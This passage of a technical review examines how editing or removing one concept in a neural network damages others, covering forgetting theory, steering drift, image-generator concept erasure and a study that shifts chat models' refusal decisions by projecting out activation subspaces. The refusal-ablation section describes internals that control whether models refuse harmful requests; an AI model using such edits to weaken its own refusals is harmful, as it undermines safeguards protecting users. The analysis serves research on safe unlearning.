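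### A model in which damage peaks at 45 degrees

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, study a much simpler learner, for which they can calculate forgetting exactly. The model multiplies an input by a vector of weights and has more weights than any one task can determine. Training on each task moves the weights to the nearest point where the error on that task is zero. The theory assumes that some weight vector of length at most 1 solves every task, and that the inputs are scaled so that no data matrix has a singular value above 1.

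Take two tasks with one example each. The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are unit vectors at an angle θ, and the correct outputs are 0 and sin θ. Weights of length 1 at right angles to *x*₁ give both answers. A model that starts with all weights at zero already gets *x*₁ right. To get *x*₂ right, training adds sin θ times *x*₂ to the weights, which changes the output on *x*₁ from 0 to

sin θ cos θ.

At 45 degrees this error is 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. The second task has no error, so averaging the squared errors over the two tasks gives a forgetting of 0.125. Forgetting is low at small angles because a model trained on the first task already nearly fits the second, so the weights hardly move. Near 90 degrees the weights move a lot, but in a direction that barely affects *x*₁.

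For two tasks with any number of examples, forgetting after one pass is at most

½ maxᵢ cos²θᵢ(1 − cos²θᵢ) = ⅛ maxᵢ sin²(2θᵢ),

where the θᵢ are the principal angles between the subspaces that the two sets of inputs span. The worst choice of correct outputs attains this value if all the non-zero singular values of the first task's data are 1. At 30 or 60 degrees the result is 0.094, and at 10 or 80 degrees it is 0.015. Forgetting is zero for every possible set of outputs only if each principal angle is either 0 or 90 degrees.

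Repeating the tasks changes which angle between them causes the most forgetting. Each round of training projects the remaining error onto one task's set of solutions and then onto the other's. This is the method of alternating projections again, which converges slowly when the angle is small. After five passes through both tasks, forgetting is greatest at about 18 degrees, where it is only 0.019.

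A long sequence of tasks can cause far more forgetting than any pair of tasks in it. Suppose there are 91 tasks, the solutions to each form a line in the plane, and each line is turned one degree from the last. Training on just two neighbouring tasks would produce a squared error of at most 0.0003 on the earlier one. After all 91, the squared error on the first task can reach 0.97, out of a maximum of 1. Each step preserves nearly all of the remaining error in the weights but turns it slightly, until it points in the direction to which the first task is most sensitive. Evron and colleagues prove that average forgetting over a suitable sequence can come arbitrarily close to 1.

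They also explain why Doan and colleagues concluded in 2021 that similar tasks carry a higher risk of forgetting. That conclusion came from an upper bound that used only the smallest principal angle. When the second task contains the first, the smallest angle is 0 and the bound is at its highest, yet nothing is forgotten.

For concept removal, however, the older conclusion is closer to the truth. Suppose the model already gives the right output on both *x*₁ and *x*₂, and an unlearning edit must change the output on *x*₂ by *r*. The smallest weight change that does this is *r* times *x*₂, and it shifts the output on *x*₁ by *r* cos θ. The squared error on *x*₁ is *r*² cos²θ, which is 0.97*r*² at 10 degrees, 0.5*r*² at 45 and zero at 90. Nearly parallel inputs are therefore among the worst cases for removal, although they are among the best for learning a compatible task. Learning is safe at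 small angles because one set of weights can fit both inputs, but when the inputs coincide, no weights can change the output on *x*₂ and preserve it on *x*₁.

### Models in which separation does harm

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes a law with the opposite sign. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each a product of two thin trainable ones. For each task, Steele takes the subspace spanned by the gradients during training, meaning the directions in which small weight changes raise the loss fastest. Forgetting is then

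*F* = α(1 − cos²θ_min) + β,

where θ_min is the smallest principal angle between the gradient subspaces of the old and new tasks. Steele's fitted α is 1.93, so forgetting is greatest when the subspaces are orthogonal.

Only part of this comes from theory. Expanding the old task's loss around the current weights gives, for a small weight change Δ, an increase of at most

‖*g*‖‖Δ‖ cos θ_min + ½*L*‖Δ‖²,

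where *g* is the gradient of the old task's loss and *L* is the largest curvature of that loss, meaning how sharply it bends. The angular term falls as the subspaces separate, which is the intuitive result. In the next line of the proof, 1 − cos²θ_min takes the place of cos θ_min, and no intermediate step justifies the swap. Steele acknowledges that the sign comes from fitting the data and suggests that, in these experiments, more diverse tasks were also easier to forget. The theorem requires β to be at least zero, yet the fitted value is −0.07.

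On synthetic tasks with prescribed angles, the correlation between 1 − cos²θ_min and forgetting was 0.994. Steele then divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks. Across pairs of these tasks, the correlation between angle and forgetting was −0.507, so larger angles tended to go with less forgetting. A layer-by-layer analysis gave a correlation of +0.525.

The confounder Steele proposes can't explain the negative correlation. Steele suggests that tasks with similar representations are easier to transfer between and so suffer less forgetting, but that would make forgetting rise with the angle. The angles were all between 45 and 71 degrees, a range in which both the derived cosine term and the regression formula decrease as the angle grows. With only eight to ten pairs of tasks, neither correlation is strong evidence. By Steele's estimate, a correlation of 0.5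 from eight pairs is compatible with true values from about −0.2 to 0.9.

Other work finds that dissimilar tasks cause more forgetting. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) gives bounds for online continual learning in which the estimated forgetting never falls as a later task becomes less similar to the first. In the paper's experiments, a final task followed four intervening ones, and forgetting of the first task rose as the final task shared fewer classes with it. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt. Examples of an earlier task reduced error on the current task when the two were similar and increased it when they were not.

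The angle in the in-context work is between the weight vectors that solve the tasks, while the angle in the regression theory is between the tasks' inputs. Two tasks can have identical inputs but require opposite outputs, so that the input angle is 0 degrees and the solution angle is 180 degrees. The finding that similar solutions help is therefore compatible with the finding that overlapping inputs do harm. If the texts to forget resemble the texts to keep but an unlearning edit requires dissimilar outputs for them, the edit combines the two harmful conditions, overlapping inputs and dissimilar solutions.

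### How the required change affects the outcome

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, follow the network's outputs instead of its weights, and their formula accounts for both directions. After training on a new task B, the outputs on the inputs of an old task A change by

Δ*f*_A = −*K*_AB(*K*_BB + λ*I*)⁻¹*r*_B.

The vector *r*_B contains the errors on B before training, and λ is the strength of a penalty for moving the weights. Each entry of *K*_AB is the dot product of the gradients for one old input and one new input. It measures how much a weight change that alters the output on the new input also alters the output on the old one. *K*_BB contains the same products for pairs of new inputs. Multiplying *r*_B by the inverse gives how much each new input must contribute to the weight change to correct the errors, and multiplying the result by *K*_AB gives the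 changes in the outputs on the old inputs. All of these quantities can be computed before training on B.

With one old and one new input, gradients of length 1 at an angle θ, and no penalty, the formula reduces to −*r*_B cos θ. Setting *r*_B to −sin θ gives Evron's two-task example, because when one solution fits both tasks, the error left to correct shrinks as the inputs become more similar. In the removal example, the required change is *r* at every angle, so the result varies with the angle only through cos θ. If dissimilar tasks require much larger corrections, damage can rise with separation over part of the range. Whether damage rises or falls with separation therefore depends on how the required change varies with the angle, which the angle alone does not determine.

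The formula is exact when training changes only a final linear layer on top of a frozen network and the loss is squared error. In that setting, the predicted and actual changes had an average cosine similarity above 0.9999 on two image transformers. It stayed above 0.99 when training changed every layer of small networks on Split-MNIST (images of handwritten digits divided into five tasks) and Split-CIFAR-10 (photographs divided the same way).

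Hidekel and Raviv also tested a simpler forecast, the overall size of *K*_AB (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Across pairs of tasks in Split-MNIST, its Spearman correlation with forgetting was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. On Split-CIFAR-10, the correlation was only 0.36, with a *p*-value of 0.053. The 30 Split-MNIST measurements come from ten pairs of tasks, each repeated with three random seeds, so they provide less evidence than 30 independent measurements would.

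The result is probably weaker partly because the forecast uses the gradients' starting values, and the gradients change during training. The output directions most exposed to forgetting had turned by an average of 26 degrees after four further tasks on Split-MNIST and by 34 degrees on Split-CIFAR-10. The size of *K*_AB also omits the errors, *r*_B, which strongly affected how the change was distributed in a control experiment on Split-MNIST. With the real errors, 78% of the squared change in old outputs lay along a single direction out of 500. When Hidekel and Raviv replaced the errors with random ones of equal total size and kept the gradients the same, the predicted change spread over the equivalent of 123 directions.

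So two edits to the same texts can do different damage because they train the model toward different outputs. For example, training a model to refuse virology questions and training it to answer them wrongly could have identical input geometry but different side effects. The formula could in principle give different estimates for the two, but it is not exact for cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models to predict probabilities. It also assumes that training settles at a minimum, whereas gradient ascent has no such minimum and continues until someone stops it.

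### Rectification and the accumulation of small errors

The formulas so far are all linear or treat the network as linear for small changes. Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, examines how a non-linear step affects cross-talk between concepts. Zhou studies steering, which adds concept directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. These directions, called features, come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

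Adding several features also produces cross-talk, in the form of small unwanted readings on all the others. Some of these readings are positive and some negative, and in a linear system they average out to zero. A rectifier, or ReLU, is a common non-linear step that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the unwanted readings follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average after the rectifier is

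σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

The negative errors no longer cancel the positive ones, so symmetric noise becomes a drift in one direction. For *k* random unit directions added in *n* dimensions, σ is about √(*k*/*n*). Adding 40 features in 4,096 dimensions gives a σ of about 0.1 and shifts each inactive feature by 0.04 on average. That shift is small, but a dictionary may contain tens of thousands of inactive features.

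The drift occurs even if the added features are perpendicular to one another, because it comes from their overlap with everything else. Alignment among them increases it. If every pair of the 40 had a cosine of 0.15, their sum would be 2.6 times as long as the sum of 40 perpendicular ones, and the drift would be 2.6 times as large. Zhou measured cosines of about that size between related features, such as different colours.

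Zhou also argues that random variation in alignment increases the average drift because drift is a convex function of alignment. But the function is a square root, which is concave, so variation around the same mean lowers the average. This error invalidates the claim that fluctuations amplify the drift, but not the basic drift result.

The paper also derives a threshold beyond which steering should collapse. Each added feature takes up some of the space, and each inactive feature rules out the region in which it would switch on. Collapse occurs when no room remains for an activation that turns on the chosen features and nothing else. With γ for the number of added features per dimension and δ for the dictionary size per dimension, the threshold γ* satisfies

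√γ* + √(2(δ − γ*) log(1/Δ_gap)) = 1,

where Δ_gap is a safety margin that depends on δ − γ*. Zhou's experiment has eight dictionary features per dimension, and for that ratio the equation has no solution. With the margin as the main text defines it, the second term alone exceeds 5. With the appendix's version, the logarithm is negative and the square root is not a real number.

The experiment used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes in which every object has a known shape, colour, material and size. Zhou trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on one layer of Qwen-VL-Chat, a vision-language model with 4,096 dimensions, and selected about 500 features that matched these attributes. Zhou then added random combinations of these features with strengths between 0.8 and 1.2, and counted a combination as collapsed once the unwanted response of the other features exceeded a tenth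 of the added vector's length. The unwanted response rose abruptly as the combinations grew, slightly earlier than in the curve for random directions.

This supports the idea that related features interfere more than random ones do. It doesn't confirm the threshold, since the printed equation can't produce the theoretical curve. Also, the collapse measure describes the autoencoder's response, not whether Qwen-VL-Chat answered questions about the scenes correctly.

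Zhou's result may not carry over directly to removal, because steering adds a vector of fixed strength whether or not the concept is present, while a projection deletes only what is there. In Zhou's autoencoder, about 40 features were active on a typical token, so projecting out 500 concept directions might change little, apart from cross-talk, on a text that involves none of those concepts. An orthogonal projection also never lengthens an activation, while adding 500 features usually does. The result applies most closely to removal that subtracts a fixed vector from every activation, which is steering with the sign reversed. This kind of removal could switch on unrelated features in the way Zhou describes. Many current language models use smoother functions than ReLU, and Zhou expects a similar but more gradual effect in them.

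### Edit size, curvature and inputs

The models differ in which angle they measure as well as in what they predict from it.

| Model | Angle or overlap between | Effect of greater overlap | What else the estimate needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and Jena | Concept subspaces | More interference | Total size of the edits |
| Evron and colleagues | Inputs of two tasks | Damage rises, then falls | Scale of the inputs, correct outputs |
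| Steele, derived | Gradients of two tasks | More damage | Gradient size, edit size, curvature |
| Steele, fitted | Gradients of two tasks | Less damage | Two fitted constants |
| Hidekel and Raviv | Output gradients on old and new inputs | More damage if the required change is fixed | Gradient sizes, errors to correct |
| Zhou | Features in a dictionary | More drift | Number and strength of features |

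Edit size matters because for a retained ability that the model has already learned well, the gradient of the loss is close to zero. The angular term in Steele's derivation then nearly vanishes, whatever the angle, and what remains is

½Δᵀ*H*Δ,

where *H* is the matrix of curvatures. Doubling the edit quadruples this damage without changing any angle.

Curvature can also matter more than the angle. Suppose the loss is 100 times as curved along one direction as along another. An edit at 84 degrees to the high-curvature direction has a squared cosine of about 0.01 with it, but the edit's small component along that direction does about as much damage as an equally large edit made entirely along the low-curvature direction.

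Curvature also determines interference between edits. If the loss has curvatures of 1 and 100 along two coordinates, the perpendicular edits (1, 1) and (1, −1) each raise it by 50.5. Together they make (2, 0), which raises the loss by only 2 because their components along the steeper coordinate cancel. Reversing the second edit to (−1, 1) keeps it perpendicular to the first, but the combined edit becomes (0, 2) and raises the loss by 200. The interference, meaning the combined increase minus the sum of the separate increases, is therefore −99 or +99 depending only on the sign of the second edit.

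Gradients and curvatures are averages over particular texts, so they depend on which texts are used. Weights that are critical for translating French may have almost no effect on arithmetic, so the same edit has a different *H* for each ability a developer wants to keep. Estimating the gradients and curvatures requires running the original model on examples of those abilities. This takes more compute than comparing subspaces, but it doesn't require applying the edit, so a measure built from these estimates could still count as a prediction.

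## Experiments that remove one concept and measure the others

Researchers can test whether overlap predicts damage in a real network by measuring the overlap between several concepts, removing one of them and scoring the model on the rest. Repeating this for every concept gives a table of damage to compare with the table of overlaps. Two teams did this in 2026, one with language models and the other with image generators. Both found a link between overlap and damage, but in both cases it is weaker than it first appears.

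### Refusal in five categories

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied how chat models refuse requests. They used two chatbots to write 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, deceptive, sexual, copyright and policy-violating. They gave the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse, and subtracted one last-token activation from the other. They then subtracted the category's average difference and kept the two directions along which the remaining differences varied most. The resulting subspace therefore excludes the average difference, which many other researchers use as the concept direction, and describes how the contrast between complying and refusing varies from one request to another within a category.

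To score the model, they asked it to begin its answer with REFUSE or COMPLY and computed a decision margin:

log *P*(REFUSE) − log *P*(COMPLY).

A rise of 1 in this margin multiplies the odds of refusing by about 2.7.

Every category ends in the same choice between two words, so the directions that carry this choice can appear in all five subspaces and make the categories look alike even when their requests differ. To prevent this, the researchers pooled the differences from all categories, picked the two principal directions that correlated most strongly with the margin, and removed them from the differences before refitting the category subspaces. The overlap score should then reflect what two categories share apart from the choice. This step lowered the average overlap from 0.833 to 0.667 in Llama-3-8B, but slightly raised it in Gemma-2-9B (from 0.246 to 0.266) and Mistral-7B (from 0.301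 to 0.332). The shared choice therefore seems to have inflated overlap only in Llama-3-8B.

To remove a category, they projected out its subspace at a single layer and recomputed the margin on held-out requests from all five categories. But they projected out the subspace before removing the decision directions from it, so the overlap scores and the removals refer to different subspaces. The table gives the average size of the shifts over the last 12 layers, regardless of direction.

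| Model | Overlap | Shift in the removed category | Mean shift in the other four | Shift from a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.667 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.266 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.332 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

A shift of 3.71 changes the odds of refusing about 41-fold, whereas deleting a random two-dimensional subspace changes them by less than 3%. The effect on the removed category is 147 to 319 times the random effect, depending on the model, so these subspaces matter to the model's answer. But the removals are barely selective, because the other categories shift by 91% to 96% as much as the removed one. Llama-3-8B has by far the highest overlap of the three models but the lowest of these percentages. This is the opposite of what we would expect if overlap drove the damage, though three models are too few to draw a conclusion.

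Smaller removals were more selective but weaker. In Gemma-2-9B, at the eighth layer from the output, deleting one direction per category shifted the removed category by 2.1 and the others by 1.2. With two directions, the shifts were 4.3 and 3.8. With three, they were 4.2 and 5.1, so the third direction increased collateral damage without strengthening the removal.

"Damage" here means only a shifted margin, which is not the same as a lost ability, and all five categories share one output, the choice between two words. Sharma and colleagues ran the same procedure on requests from existing safety benchmarks and on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims, but in each case they scored only related categories. They did not test whether a removal harms arithmetic or translation.

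### The removed category matters more than the pair

The effects are highly asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the policy category lowers the margin on harmful requests by 6.71, while removing the harmful category at the same layer lowers the margin on policy-violating requests by only 0.21. The overlap score is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry.

The difference has little to do with the specific pair of categories. Removing the policy category lowers the margin by 6.7 to 8.7 in all five categories, and removing the harmful category lowers it by 0.2 to 0.5 in all five. Across the 25 combinations of removed and scored category, the removed category accounts for 99% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B and 99.8% in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3-8B it accounts for 31% and the scored category for another 60%, which leaves about 8% for anything specific to the pair. Each removal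 may bias the model toward one of the two words regardless of the request. If so, the experiment mostly measures that bias, and only to a small extent damage that spreads from one category to another.

Sharma and colleagues also correlated overlap with the size of the shift, using every ordered pair of categories at each of the last 12 layers. The correlation was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B, so overlap accounts for 3% to 18% of the variance. Across all layers of larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a qualitatively different trend.

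Even these figures may overstate how well overlap predicts which pairs interact. In the larger models, overlap and shifts are both small in the early layers and larger in the later ones, which would produce a positive correlation even if overlap had no bearing on which pairs interact. The result also depends on how many decision directions the researchers delete before measuring overlap. In Llama-3-8B, the correlation falls from 0.54 with one direction deleted to 0.02 with four. The researchers chose two partly because that number gives a strong correlation.

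Measurement error can have the opposite effect and hide a real relation. When Sharma and colleagues refitted the subspaces on resampled requests, estimates of the same category overlapped by 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. At the same layer, the subspaces of different categories overlapped by 0.54, 0.31 and 0.31. They call the estimates stable because chance overlap is only about 0.0005, but in Mistral-7B two estimates of one category are hardly more alike than two different categories. With subspaces this noisy, a high correlation would be unlikely even if the relation were real.

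In individual cases, overlap can be a very poor predictor of how much removing one category shifts another. Among the benchmark requests in Gemma-2-9B, the violence category overlaps with each of seven others by at most 0.11, yet removing it shifts all seven by 2.5 to 2.9. Two categories of illegal activity overlap by 0.68, but removing either one shifts the other by less than 1.

Sharma and colleagues also split pairs of overlapping subspaces into shared directions, where the principal angle is at most 60 degrees, and private directions, which are the rest. If the shared directions caused the damage to other categories, deleting a category's private directions should affect only that category. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the deceptive category's private directions shifted the deceptive margin by 1.14 and the sexual category's margin by 1.13. The shift was smaller than when the full subspace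 was deleted, but no more selective.

### Decision coupling

To explain the asymmetry, Sharma and colleagues introduce decision coupling, the angle between a category's subspace and the two-dimensional decision subspace. When the angle is small, deleting the category also deletes much of the decision subspace, which carries the choice between refusing and complying, so every category's margin should change. Unlike overlap, this angle depends only on the removed category, so it suits an effect that depends mainly on which category is removed. They conclude that strong side effects occur mostly when overlap is high and the angle is small.

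The angles Sharma and colleagues report for individual categories fit poorly with their main conclusion that smaller angles go with stronger effects. In Mistral-7B, the deceptive category lies closest to the decision subspace, at 35 degrees, but removing it shifts the margins by only about 0.5. The sexual and policy categories lie at 56 and 65 degrees, and removing either one shifts the margins by around 16. In Gemma-2-9B, the deceptive category is nearly perpendicular to the decision subspace, at 75 degrees, but removing it has one of the two largest effects. In Llama-3-8B, all five angles fall between 6 and 10 degrees, so they can't explain any differences between the categories' effects. For the larger models, Sharma and colleagues report that larger angles go with stronger effects in several cases.

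There is also some circularity, since the researchers choose the decision directions by their correlation with the margin and then measure damage as a shift in the margin. Still, the idea behind decision coupling is sensible, because damage must depend on how the deleted directions affect the output as well as on which concepts share them. A developer worried about translation would need the equivalent directions, which decide which word the model writes next in the other language.

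### Overlapping regions in image generators

Damage is clearer in the image study, because a viewer can check whether a picture shows a given concept, such as a donkey. Wang and colleagues worked mainly with Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps guided by a prompt. They ran the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept word. Halfway through the model's 50 steps, they recorded one activation vector per prompt from a layer where the text influences the image. They treat a concept as the region that its activations occupy, expanded by a small radius so that it has a volume.

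Their entanglement coefficient, κ, is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

κ = (volume shared with other concepts) / (volume of the target's region).

Such volumes can't be computed directly in a high-dimensional space, so Wang and colleagues estimate the overlap by counting points. Their estimate is the share of the target concept's points that lie within a threshold distance of at least one point from a neighbouring concept. The threshold is the median distance between pairs of the target's own points. The estimate is 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. With mare as the only neighbouring concept, the estimate for horse is 0.78.

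The coefficient κ compares regions, while the overlap score compares linear subspaces, so they can give opposite results. Suppose horse prompts give values around 1 along some axis and donkey prompts give values around 3. Both concepts lie along the same line, so their overlap score is 1, but their regions don't touch, so κ is 0. Two clouds of points stretched along perpendicular axes can also cross in the middle, which gives an overlap score of 0 and a κ above 0. The image results are therefore evidence about whether shared representations predict damage, but they don't test whether principal angles do.

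The estimate also depends on the layer and step at which it is measured. Across six layers, the value for castle ranges from 0.00 to 0.39, and at one layer it is higher than the value for cat. At step 10 instead of step 25, the value for castle rises to 0.77, close to the values for the animals. The order of the targets is more stable than their values. Wang and colleagues report that castle stays at 0.27 whether they count one neighbour or nine, but this conflicts with their finding that each of castle's neighbours covers only 5% to 12% of its points.

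### A lower bound on the damage

From the coefficient, Wang and colleagues derive a minimum for collateral damage. Let ε be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target after the edit, and let γ be the average distance by which the edit moves activations on prompts for other concepts. Then

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/*L*,

where *L* is the most that the probability of producing a concept can change per unit of distance in activation space.

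A prompt that always produced a horse must now do so with probability at most ε, so its activation must move by at least (1 − ε)/*L*. Activations from other concepts' prompts must move at least as far if they lie in the shared part of the region. If the fraction of such prompts is at least κ, the average movement is at least κ(1 − ε)/*L*.

Wang and colleagues estimate *L* at 0.174 from hundreds of pairs of prompts. An edit that leaves at most a 5% chance of producing the target must then move the target's activations by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5. Multiplying this by κ gives the minimum average movement of other concepts, which is 4.9 when the target is dog and 1.5 when it is castle. A movement of 5.5 in the target is realistic, since six methods for erasing horse moved the horse activations by roughly 6 to 16.

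The third step is the weakest because κ is a share of the target's region, while the bound requires a share of the prompts for all other concepts, and the two shares can be very different. Seven of the 65 concepts in the study's vocabulary are neighbours of horse. Even if every neighbour prompt landed in the horse region, that would be 11% of the prompts for the other 64 concepts, not 81%. One method, STEREO, moved horse's neighbours by about 9.0 and unrelated controls by 2.1. If the remaining 57 concepts moved as little as the controls, the average over all 64 would be about 2.9, but the bound requires more than 4 when *L* is 0.174. The bound is more plausible if the average covers only neighbours.

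The definition of *L* is also hard to reconcile with overlapping regions. If a horse prompt always produces a horse and a donkey prompt never does, their activations must be at least 1/0.174, or 5.7, apart. Two such concepts can then overlap only because the regions are thickened, and the proof extends the minimum movement to the thickened region only by appealing to continuity.

γ also measures how far activations move, not whether the model loses an ability. *L* limits how much a given movement can change the picture, but there is no corresponding minimum, so a donkey's activations could move by 5 and still produce a donkey. Experiments have to test whether overlap predicts lost abilities.

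### Thirteen methods and ten targets

Wang and colleagues erased each of the five targets separately with thirteen methods, although one method could not handle castle. An automatic classifier then judged the pictures. Neighbour preservation is the share of pictures of neighbouring concepts that the classifier still recognises, expressed as a percentage of the original model's share.

Averaged over the targets, no method both suppressed the target in more than 90% of direct requests and preserved more than 80% of neighbour accuracy. STEREO, which searches for text inputs that still bring the target back and suppresses the whole subspace they span, suppressed 99.8% of target pictures but preserved only 18.0% of neighbour accuracy. UCE, which rewrites weights in one computed step, suppressed 80.6% and preserved 88.6%. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the parts of the network most associated with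 the target, came closest to doing both, suppressing 94.2% and preserving 76.4%. Unrelated controls stayed above 85% for every method except STEREO, so most of the damage was to neighbours.

The table gives neighbour preservation for three methods that fine-tune the model.

| Target | κ | STEREO | AdvUnlearn | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 | 83.10 | 83.03 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 | 72.40 | 87.35 |
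| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 | 71.42 | 81.12 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 | 67.37 | 58.02 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 | 63.05 | 93.51 |

Under STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which both train against attempts to recover the target, preservation of neighbouring concepts falls with every increase in κ. Under ESD, an older and usually milder method, the neighbours of the most entangled target were preserved best. But ESD suppressed only 75% of dogs, compared with 94.5% of bears, so the two results are not comparable. STEREO gives a fairer test because it suppressed at least 93% of every target.

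Wang and colleagues tested only five targets. Five values fall in perfectly descending order by chance once in 120 times, and trying several methods makes it more likely that at least one gives that order. Four of the targets are animals with κ between 0.77 and 0.89, so castle is the only one with low entanglement. The relation also isn't proportional. Under STEREO, preservation falls by 4 points from castle to cat, where κ rises by 0.50, and by 26 points from cat to dog, where κ rises by only 0.12.

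To fill the gap, they added snake, fish, tree, butterfly and car, with κ between 0.37 and 0.83, and tested four methods on them. Average preservation again fell with each increase in κ, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. Rank correlations within single methods ranged from −0.2 to −0.7, and none was significant on its own. Across all ten targets, the rank correlation is −0.81 for STEREO, −0.53 for SalUn, −0.33 for EDiff and −0.15 for ESD. κ therefore predicts damage fairly well for STEREO, the most aggressive method, but is close to useless for ESD, the mildest. Uneven removal probably explains some of this difference, since ESD suppressed 98% of snakes but only 40% of trees.

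Wang and colleagues checked the bound directly by measuring how far STEREO moved the activations of neighbours. The bound refers to a single layer, but the distances are proportional to κ only when κ comes from the earlier layer where they estimated it. The distance was 75.9 for castle and between 233 and 257 for the four animals, which is almost exactly proportional to those estimates. These distances are larger than the ones above because they did not average over positions in the image. At the layer where they measured the distances, κ is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, yet cat's neighbours moved three times as far as castle's.

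The coefficient works better as a rough screen. In the results for individual targets, castle and snake were the only two for which any method achieved both more than 90% suppression and more than 80% neighbour preservation. They also had the lowest κ, so a developer could have identified them before editing the model.

The screen has to be recalibrated for each model. In SDXL, a larger image generator, castle has a κ of 0.72. Erasing cat from SDXL with ESD preserved 90.9% of neighbour accuracy, compared with 85.0% for castle and 77.1% for dog. This again follows the order of κ, but with only three targets. FLUX, which processes text and image together, has no layer like the one Wang and colleagues used, and their substitute measure came out near 1 even for unrelated pairs. Erasing dog, cat or castle from FLUX still cut neighbour preservation to between 36% and 41%, while controls stayed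 above 95%.

### Artist styles and distant damage

All ten targets are kinds of object. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) report in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* that erasing an artist's style seems to spread damage more widely. For each erased concept, they chose 24 others: eight that were near it in meaning, context, scene and style, eight at a middle distance and eight far away. They then measured how much the pictures of each changed. If the change were spread evenly, each group would account for a third of it.

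For objects, 39.4% of the change fell on the near group and 29.4% on the far group. For styles, the change was spread almost evenly, with 34.5% on the near group and 32.5% on the far group. Of the eight concepts that changed most, 46.5% were in the near group for objects and 37.0% for styles.

Erasing a style also involves more of the network than erasing an object or a celebrity. Zhang and colleagues copied the edited model's cross-attention layers, where the text acts on the image, into the original model one at a time. The most effective of the 16 layers accounted for 21% of the total effect for styles, 26% for objects and 72% for celebrities. An edit that must change many layers has more opportunities to disturb unrelated concepts, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this directly.

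Their measure counts any visual change, including harmless ones, and shows how the damage is distributed but not how much there is in total. They also sorted concepts by human notions of similarity, so overlap in the activations might still have predicted which concepts were damaged. But the even spread does mean that a developer who checks a style removal only against similar styles could miss most of the damage. An estimate like Wang and colleagues', which counts only overlap with a handful of neighbours, could miss it for the same reason.

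### Making the directions more orthogonal

Comparisons between concepts within a finished model can be confounded, because concepts that overlap more may differ in other ways that matter. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, changed the angles between features directly. They started from a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 feature directions and trained it further with a penalty on the squared cosines between those directions. They then inserted it halfway through Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. They did this with four penalty strengths, including zero, which produced four versions of the model whose features were aligned to different degrees.

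Their theory gives an upper bound on the mismatch between the output one intends when changing a feature and the output one gets. The part of the bound that comes from the change itself is proportional to

δ²(*d* − 1)μ,

where δ is the size of the change, *d* the number of features and μ the average squared cosine between two of them. With 65,536 features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, no penalty can bring (*d* − 1)μ below 27. The derivation assumes that the model reads its features linearly, whereas the autoencoder keeps only the 20 strongest at a time, which should filter out much of the cross-talk.

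Miller and colleagues found 12 features that stood for men's first names and swapped one for another while the model solved word problems. They tested every ordered pair of names on 30 problems, for a total of 3,960 trials per version. Without the penalty, the new name appeared in 62.2% of the answers. With the strictest penalty, it appeared in 74.9%, and accuracy didn't change significantly.

Side effects improved much less, and only under the strictest penalty. One measure, how much of the original wording survived the swap, rose from 0.763 without the penalty to 0.773 with the strictest one, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. It fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two milder penalties. A second measure, the difference between the features active before and after the swap, also improved a little under the strictest penalty and got worse under the milder ones. If smaller cosines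 reliably meant less spill-over, the milder penalties should have helped too.

These trials also provide little evidence about removal alone, because each one replaces the deleted feature with another, and changing a name does not affect the arithmetic. The four versions were trained differently, so they differ in more than their angles. For language models more generally, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent when one of them is ablated.

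### From one removal to several

These experiments removed each concept from an unedited model, so the results give the sum of the individual losses but don't show how removals interfere with each other. Suppose removing horses and removing tigers each spoils a fifth of a model's zebra pictures. After both removals, 80% of the zebra pictures would be unspoiled if the two removals spoil the same pictures, and 60% or fewer if they spoil different ones.

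Adding up the margin changes reported by Sharma and colleagues would be no safer, because effects in Gemma-2-9B don't add up even within a single removal. Deleting half of the component along the deceptive category's subspace shifted that category's margin by 0.76, while deleting all of it shifted the margin by 3.26. Removing the policy category lowers the margin on harmful requests by 6.71 and removing the copyright category raises it by 2.85. A simple sum would give a fall of 3.86 for removing both, which could therefore be wrong.

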